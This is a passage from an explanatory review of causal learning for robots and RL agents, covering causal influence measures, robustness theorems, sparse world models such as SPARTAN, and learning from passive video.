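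Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Their method requires someone to divide the world into objects in advance, just as Sontakke and colleagues gave their robot the position of each block. The estimate also depends on an accurate model, and Seitzer's team found that neural networks sometimes have difficulty learning how actions affect objects.

### Later uses of the measure

Researchers beyond the original authors have since used the measure, and Schölkopf is not an author of the two robotics papers that develop it most fully. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), which Martius wrote with Núria Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and others, applies it to robots that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Suppose a cabinet is open in every recording of a robot opening a microwave. A robot that learns from these recordings may fail when the cabinet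 is closed, even though the cabinet does not affect the microwave.

The method finds the objects that the robot is not influencing at a given moment and replaces their states with ones from other recordings. The robot therefore also trains on examples with the cabinet closed, though nobody recorded any. These examples are realistic only if objects rarely affect each other, which is plausible for cabinets and microwaves but less so for a stack of plates. The method also does not check whether an object's new state puts it within the robot's reach, so a few of the examples may be physically impossible.

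Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen, with the other objects in combinations that did not appear in the recordings. With the extra examples, the robot moved the kettle 81 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent without them, and opened the microwave 75 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. But it succeeded with the stove burner and the sliding cabinet only about one time in seven, and almost never with the light switch or the hinged cabinet. The researchers suspect that the recordings did not show how to begin these tasks from the arm's starting position, which swapping objects cannot fix. In another task, pushing two cubes, the extra examples helped when the robot had only a fifth of the data but made little difference when it had all of it.

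*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a project at ETH Zurich, used influence as a reward to train a four-legged robot to push boxes with its body. After training in simulation, the policy worked on a real robot without further training. The robot pushed a 5.5 kg box while a motion-capture system tracked them both.

The influence reward depended heavily on the robot's model of physics. It worked poorly when the robot had to learn the physics of pushing from scratch, but well once the researchers supplied a simple formula for how a pushed box moves and let a network learn the corrections. They also tested a reward for novelty, which made the robot wander about uselessly when it covered the whole state. When limited to the box, the novelty reward did as well as the influence reward in the simplest task and came second to it when there were walls in the way. This again suggests that much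 of the benefit comes from directing the robot's attention to the right object, although rewarding influence helps further in harder tasks.

Others have applied the measure in settings further from the original one. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses influence between cooperating agents as a reward, and *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025) uses the original measure to guide learning in a virtual-reality system.

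The original measure covers only an action's direct effect on an object. If a robot pushes one block into another, it needs to know how the blocks affect each other. Seitzer and colleagues called this the next step towards "artificial scientists". *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates a similar quantity for each pair of objects, and a world model called SPARTAN also learns which objects influence which.

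### Why does a trained policy succeed or fail?

A robot may have full control of its table-tennis racket and still miss the ball. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use interventions to find out what makes a trained policy do well or badly. Schölkopf and Michel Besserve jointly supervised the work, which was published at ICLR in April 2026.

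The researchers run the trained policy and add a small random shift to each of its actions, then record how the total reward changes. An episode contains thousands of numbers, so they train a program to compress it into a model with just two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y:

Y = αZ + noise

One learned function calculates Z from all the states and actions in the episode. Another calculates how much a given set of shifts should change Z. Training makes the small model respond to the shifts as much like the full system as possible. The researchers can then examine the two functions to see which positions, speeds or actions raise the reward, and at which moments.

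Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of systems, there is at most one perfect summary of this kind, apart from the choice of scale and zero point. This matters because an explanation would be of little use if many others fitted equally well. But the proof requires the two models to agree for every possible set of shifts, and an experiment can try only some of them. Nobody has shown that real robots belong to this class, either.

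In the first task, the policy had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The physics is the same on both sides, but the method showed that one policy did better when the pendulum started on the right. Kekić and colleagues' conference slides (2026) give average scores of −28.0 from the right and −30.4 from the left, where closer to zero is better. Another policy tended to let the pendulum tip over at the top and swing it all the way round again. The method correctly indicated that more torque in the opposite direction would have prevented this.

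The second task was a simulation of a real table-tennis robot with air-driven muscles. The policy scored well when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and badly when the arm swung forward too early. Balls that bounced near the net or travelled towards the outside edge of the table were harder to return, and a check of 400 missed balls was consistent with this. An earlier, linear version of the method had shown that the moments around contact mattered most, but it could not show which ball positions were difficult, and it did not reveal the difference between the pendulum's two sides.

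Only some of these findings rest on intervention. The researchers shifted the torque, so they have direct evidence of its effect, but the pendulum's starting side and the ball's path varied on their own. Anyone who thought to sort the episodes by starting side would have found the same difference, so the method's contribution there was to identify starting side as the variable to check.

Explaining the policy also takes far more data than training it. The table-tennis policy was trained on three million time steps, or roughly 30,000 balls, while the explanation used 10 million balls. At one ball every five seconds, a real robot would have to play non-stop for about 19 months to collect that much data.

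## Does causal learning make agents robust to changed conditions?

A robot that uses colour to sort blocks by weight will fail when someone repaints them, unless it knows that paint doesn't change weight. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove more generally that an agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Gupta and colleagues cite this theorem when they call causality essential for robots.

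### A theorem about robust agents

The theorem concerns an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and that of the best possible policy.

Richens and Everitt change the environment through local interventions, which fix, shift or reverse a variable regardless of the other variables' values. They also allow mixtures, such as reversing a variable with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaving it alone. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

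Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent acts optimally under every such mixture, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient to find policies with low regret.

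The box of blocks, where the maker painted nine in ten heavy blocks red and nine in ten light ones blue, shows why this works. A robot sees only the colour and must put each block in a bin for heavy blocks or a bin for light ones. Now imagine a second box with exactly the same counts, where the maker chose the colours first and the red paint usually contains a lot of lead. The robot's usual rule is "red means heavy", but what it should do after a change depends on the box:

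| Change | Box 1: weight affects colour | Box 2: colour affects weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse every colour | Reverse the rule | Keep the rule |
| Reverse every weight | Keep the rule | Reverse the rule |

In the first box, the maker paints each block after its weight changes, so red blocks are still mostly heavy. In the second, the maker paints the blocks before their weights change, so red blocks are now mostly light. In each box, the right rule is correct for 90 per cent of blocks and the wrong one for 10 per cent. A robot with low regret must therefore respond differently in the two boxes, and its responses show the direction of causation.

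An optimal robot's choices under mixtures of changed and unchanged conditions reveal the underlying probabilities. Suppose 80 per cent of the blocks in another box are heavy, and the robot has to guess the weight of an unseen block. Someone replaces the block with a light one with probability q. The robot switches its guess from "heavy" to "light" when q passes 0.375, because at q = 0.375 the chance that the block is heavy is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. An observer who sees the robot switch at that value can calculate the original 80 per cent.

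The theorem has some demanding assumptions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine the payoff. Sorting blocks satisfies this, but pushing them to a target does not.
- The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to.
- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, which is far more than anyone could ask of a real robot.

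Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the first assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs. They also expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, though less.

The theorem holds however the agent was trained. The agent could have learned from its own experiments or from recordings of someone else's, as long as its training data were enough to identify the causal model. Without further assumptions, an agent cannot distinguish the two boxes using the counts alone, but it could using a video of someone reversing the colours. The theorem therefore supports the view that robust agents need causal knowledge, but it does not show that they must get it by intervening themselves. It also doesn't require a causal graph inside the agent. A large network with no built-in causal structure would satisfy it if the network made the right choices.

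Richens and other colleagues followed this with *General agents contain world models* (2025), which covers agents whose actions change their environment. They show that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that one can extract this model from its policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything. These theorems also concern what a capable agent must know and do not explain how it acquired that knowledge.

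### Ten thousand policies for one robot finger

Real robots fall far short of these ideal agents, so how well they cope with change has to be tested by experiment. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021), Träuble, Dittadi and eight colleagues, including Schölkopf, ran a large experiment to find out which ways of encoding camera images lead to robust policies.

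The researchers used a single finger of the TriFinger robot, which had to reach a cube or push it to a target. An encoder, trained beforehand on simulated images, compressed each camera image into ten numbers. The policy received these numbers along with the finger's joint angles and velocities. They trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies, which took about 87 years of processor time. Almost all the policies learned their task, whereas Wang's agents had failed to learn from images in the same simulator.

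The encoders had seen cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of those colours. Träuble and colleagues then tested the policies with the other four colours, with colours that were new to the encoder as well, and with a sphere instead of a cube. When the sphere had a familiar colour, every reaching policy brought the finger to within 5 cm of it on average. When the sphere's colour was new to the encoder too, almost 70 per cent of the policies did.

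They also ran 960 of the reaching policies on the physical robot without further training, and many came close to a red cube. They then picked 50 policies whose encoders looked promising for a harder test with green and blue cubes, and about 80 per cent of these got within 5 cm. Some pushing policies also worked on the real robot, but the evidence for them is a set of selected recordings rather than a success rate.

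A simple test of the encoder predicted robustness best. The researchers trained a small network to read the cube's position and other facts from the encoder's ten output numbers, then measured the network's errors on images unlike those it had trained on. Encoders with low errors on this test tended to produce policies that coped with similar changes. Adding noise to the images while training the encoder also improved robustness, as did a penalty that pushed the policy to rely on fewer inputs.

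Disentanglement did not help. An encoder is disentangled when each of the ten numbers tracks a different property, such as the cube's colour or position. Disentangled encoders did slightly better with the held-out colours, but the advantage disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared encoders from which a network could read the cube's properties equally well.

The study is good evidence that separating the variables is not enough for robustness. This is awkward for Schölkopf's argument, since that separation is a large part of what causal representation learning is supposed to achieve. But the encoders learned from still images, which show what varies but not how one variable affects another. Most of the tests also changed only the object's appearance, such as a cube's color, which doesn't affect how a finger can reach it. The study does not test whether a model of causal mechanisms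 would do better.

### A world model with few links

*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2025) tests robustness more directly, using a world model that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. The model is built around the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, so it is designed to adapt to changed conditions by updating only a small part of itself.

A 2024 preprint described the model as learning "local causal structures". The version published at NeurIPS 2025 has a new subtitle and uses the term "interaction structures", though its abstract still says the model can learn local causal graphs.

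The model works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each object into a token, which is a list of numbers describing its state.
2. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from these tokens to predict each object's next state. An ordinary transformer gives every token at least a little weight. SPARTAN switches each link between two tokens on or off, with a probability that depends on their present states.
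3. The program counts every path along which information can travel. If the first layer links an arm to one block and the second layer links that block to another, the arm can affect the prediction for the second block without a direct link.
4. Training reduces the expected number of paths as far as it can without making the predictions worse than those of a fully connected model.
5. Each altered environment, such as one with weaker gravity, gets a learned token of its own. The model has to find out which objects this token should link to, and the penalty on paths encourages it to choose as few as possible.
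6. In a new environment, the model observes a few sequences and adjusts only a new environment token, leaving everything else as it was.

Step 4 can be written as

minimise E[number of paths] subject to E[prediction error] ≤ τ,

where τ is the error of the fully connected model. Without this limit, a strong penalty could remove all the links, because a model with no links has the fewest possible paths.

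In the preprint, Lei and colleagues report comparing SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and with a model that learns one fixed graph for all situations. The tests used a version of the video game Pong with altered rules, a two-dimensional physics simulator called CREATE, and recordings of real traffic. A graph error is a link the model wrongly adds or leaves out.

| Test | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | Fixed graph |
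|---|---|---|---|
| Graph errors, Pong | 1.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Graph errors, CREATE | 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Graph errors, traffic | 6.8 | 10.6 | not tested |
| Change in prediction error after removing irrelevant objects, Pong | 25% | 1,140% | 22% |
| The same, CREATE | 29% | 138% | 74% |
| The same, traffic | 14% | 33% | not tested |

SPARTAN's graphs were much more accurate in the simulators. For traffic, Lei and colleagues compared the graphs with people's judgements of which vehicles mattered, and they call these judgements subjective. SPARTAN predicted about as accurately as the ordinary transformer despite its missing links. The ordinary transformer's predictions became much worse when irrelevant objects disappeared, so it had evidently come to rely on them. The fixed graph was as robust as SPARTAN in Pong, where the same objects affect each other nearly all the time, but not in CREATE,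 where the links change with the situation.

In the adaptation test, each model received five sequences from an altered environment. SPARTAN had the lowest error both in environments that had appeared in training and in new ones. In the environments from training, it often did as well as if it had been given the environment's identity. The new Pong environments combined changes seen in training, and the new CREATE environments had different numbers of objects.

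Some of this advantage may come from the environment token rather than the sparse links. The ordinary transformer had to adapt by fine-tuning on the five sequences, while SPARTAN had only one token to adjust. A fully connected transformer with its own environment tokens would have been a useful comparison. Lei and colleagues also point out that there may be no token that fits a new kind of behaviour, such as a ball that teleports. Fine-tuning could learn such behaviour given enough data.

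SPARTAN learns entirely from recordings and never chose an action. In the simulators, researchers altered the environments and labelled each recording with its environment. The results are evidence that a sparse model can adapt well to changed conditions, but they don't cover agents that learn by intervening. They also concern only predictions, since no robot used the model to carry out a task.

### How sparse are the worlds that robots live in?

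Penalizing causal links should help only if there are few real ones. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked whether there are few in eight standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, running, and catching a ball in a cup. They used the simulator's equations to calculate how a tiny change in each state variable or action would affect every state variable one step later. If the effect is zero in every possible situation, there is no causal link.

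They collected a million steps per task from trained policies. Of the 1,072 possible effects of one state variable on another across the eight tasks, only 67 (about 6 per cent) were always zero, and four tasks had no such effects. Every possible effect of an action was nonzero at least once. Even these figures may overstate the sparsity, because an effect that was zero throughout the sample could be nonzero outside it.

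Many causal links were active only some of the time. When a robot finger spun an object, more links were active while the finger touched it than while it spun freely. In the ball-and-cup task, links disappeared when the string went slack. The set of active links usually stayed the same for several steps and then changed abruptly, often when two things touched or separated.

These findings count against world models that learn one sparse graph for all situations, but much less against SPARTAN and causal action influence, which both use local causal graphs. The choice of tasks also matters, because most of these variables describe parts of a single body. A runner's hip and knee affect each other all the time, while two blocks on a table usually don't.

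Pandaram and colleagues counted how many links exist, whereas the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis concerns how many links change when conditions do. Their study therefore doesn't rule out that a densely connected robot could need only a small repair after one of its motors wears out.

They also found that a simple neural network does not discover the sparsity by itself. Even when they trained it on the true effects, it produced far too few zeros. Penalising all effects produced more zeros but worsened its predictions. Penalising only the effects that should be zero avoided this problem, but it requires knowing in advance which ones those are. They did not test a network with on-off links.

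### Can an agent learn about causes by watching?

If SPARTAN can learn from recordings, an agent may not need to intervene during training. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that an agent can learn how to experiment by studying recordings of experiments.

Suppose the recordings show an expert lifting each block to find out whether it is heavy, then putting it in the right bin. An agent that imitates the expert may learn the strategy "lift first, then sort". It can then sort blocks that look nothing like those in the recordings, because it can lift each one to find out whether it is heavy. In experiments, agents trained this way discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Explanations in words helped in more complex environments.

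This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent must learn by intervening, but the agent still has to intervene when it meets a new block, and someone had to carry out the recorded experiments. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that active learning can be much more effective, and they expect agents fine-tuned in an active setting to develop more robust strategies. They leave open whether passive learning would work in practice without some of their simplifying assumptions.

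Recent robot models rely on much more passive data. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. The network learned to predict the learned features of missing parts of a video instead of reconstructing every pixel. They then trained a version that also uses a robot's actions, with less than 62 hours of robot video.

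The researchers installed V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories. They gave it a picture of the desired result, and it searched for actions whose predicted outcome matched the picture. The arms could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, and the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that they did so without any reward or training for the specific task. Recordings labelled with actions are scarce, as Gupta and colleagues complained, but these results suggest that a robot may need surprisingly few of them.

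Working in an unfamiliar laboratory is a change of conditions, but a different kind from the changes in the block experiments. A model could handle new backgrounds and still predict that a 0.75 kg block will move like a light one.

Such comparisons are harder because researchers use "world model" to mean different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is used for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. A video generator can produce a convincing video of a falling cup without being able to predict how a particular motor command would affect the cup.

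In these 62 hours of recordings, people operated robot arms by remote control, and each command was an intervention on the arm. A model can learn the effects of those commands, but it may be misled if the operator relied on information the camera missed, like the operator who felt each block's weight before pushing it.

Internet video contains interventions too, since people in videos push, drop and open things. But the viewer sees only the movements and has to guess what the person was trying to do and why. People usually open umbrellas because they have noticed rain, so a model could learn that umbrellas predict rain, but it would need other evidence to learn that opening one doesn't cause rain. A million hours of video probably includes a few clips of people opening umbrellas indoors, which would help provide that evidence.
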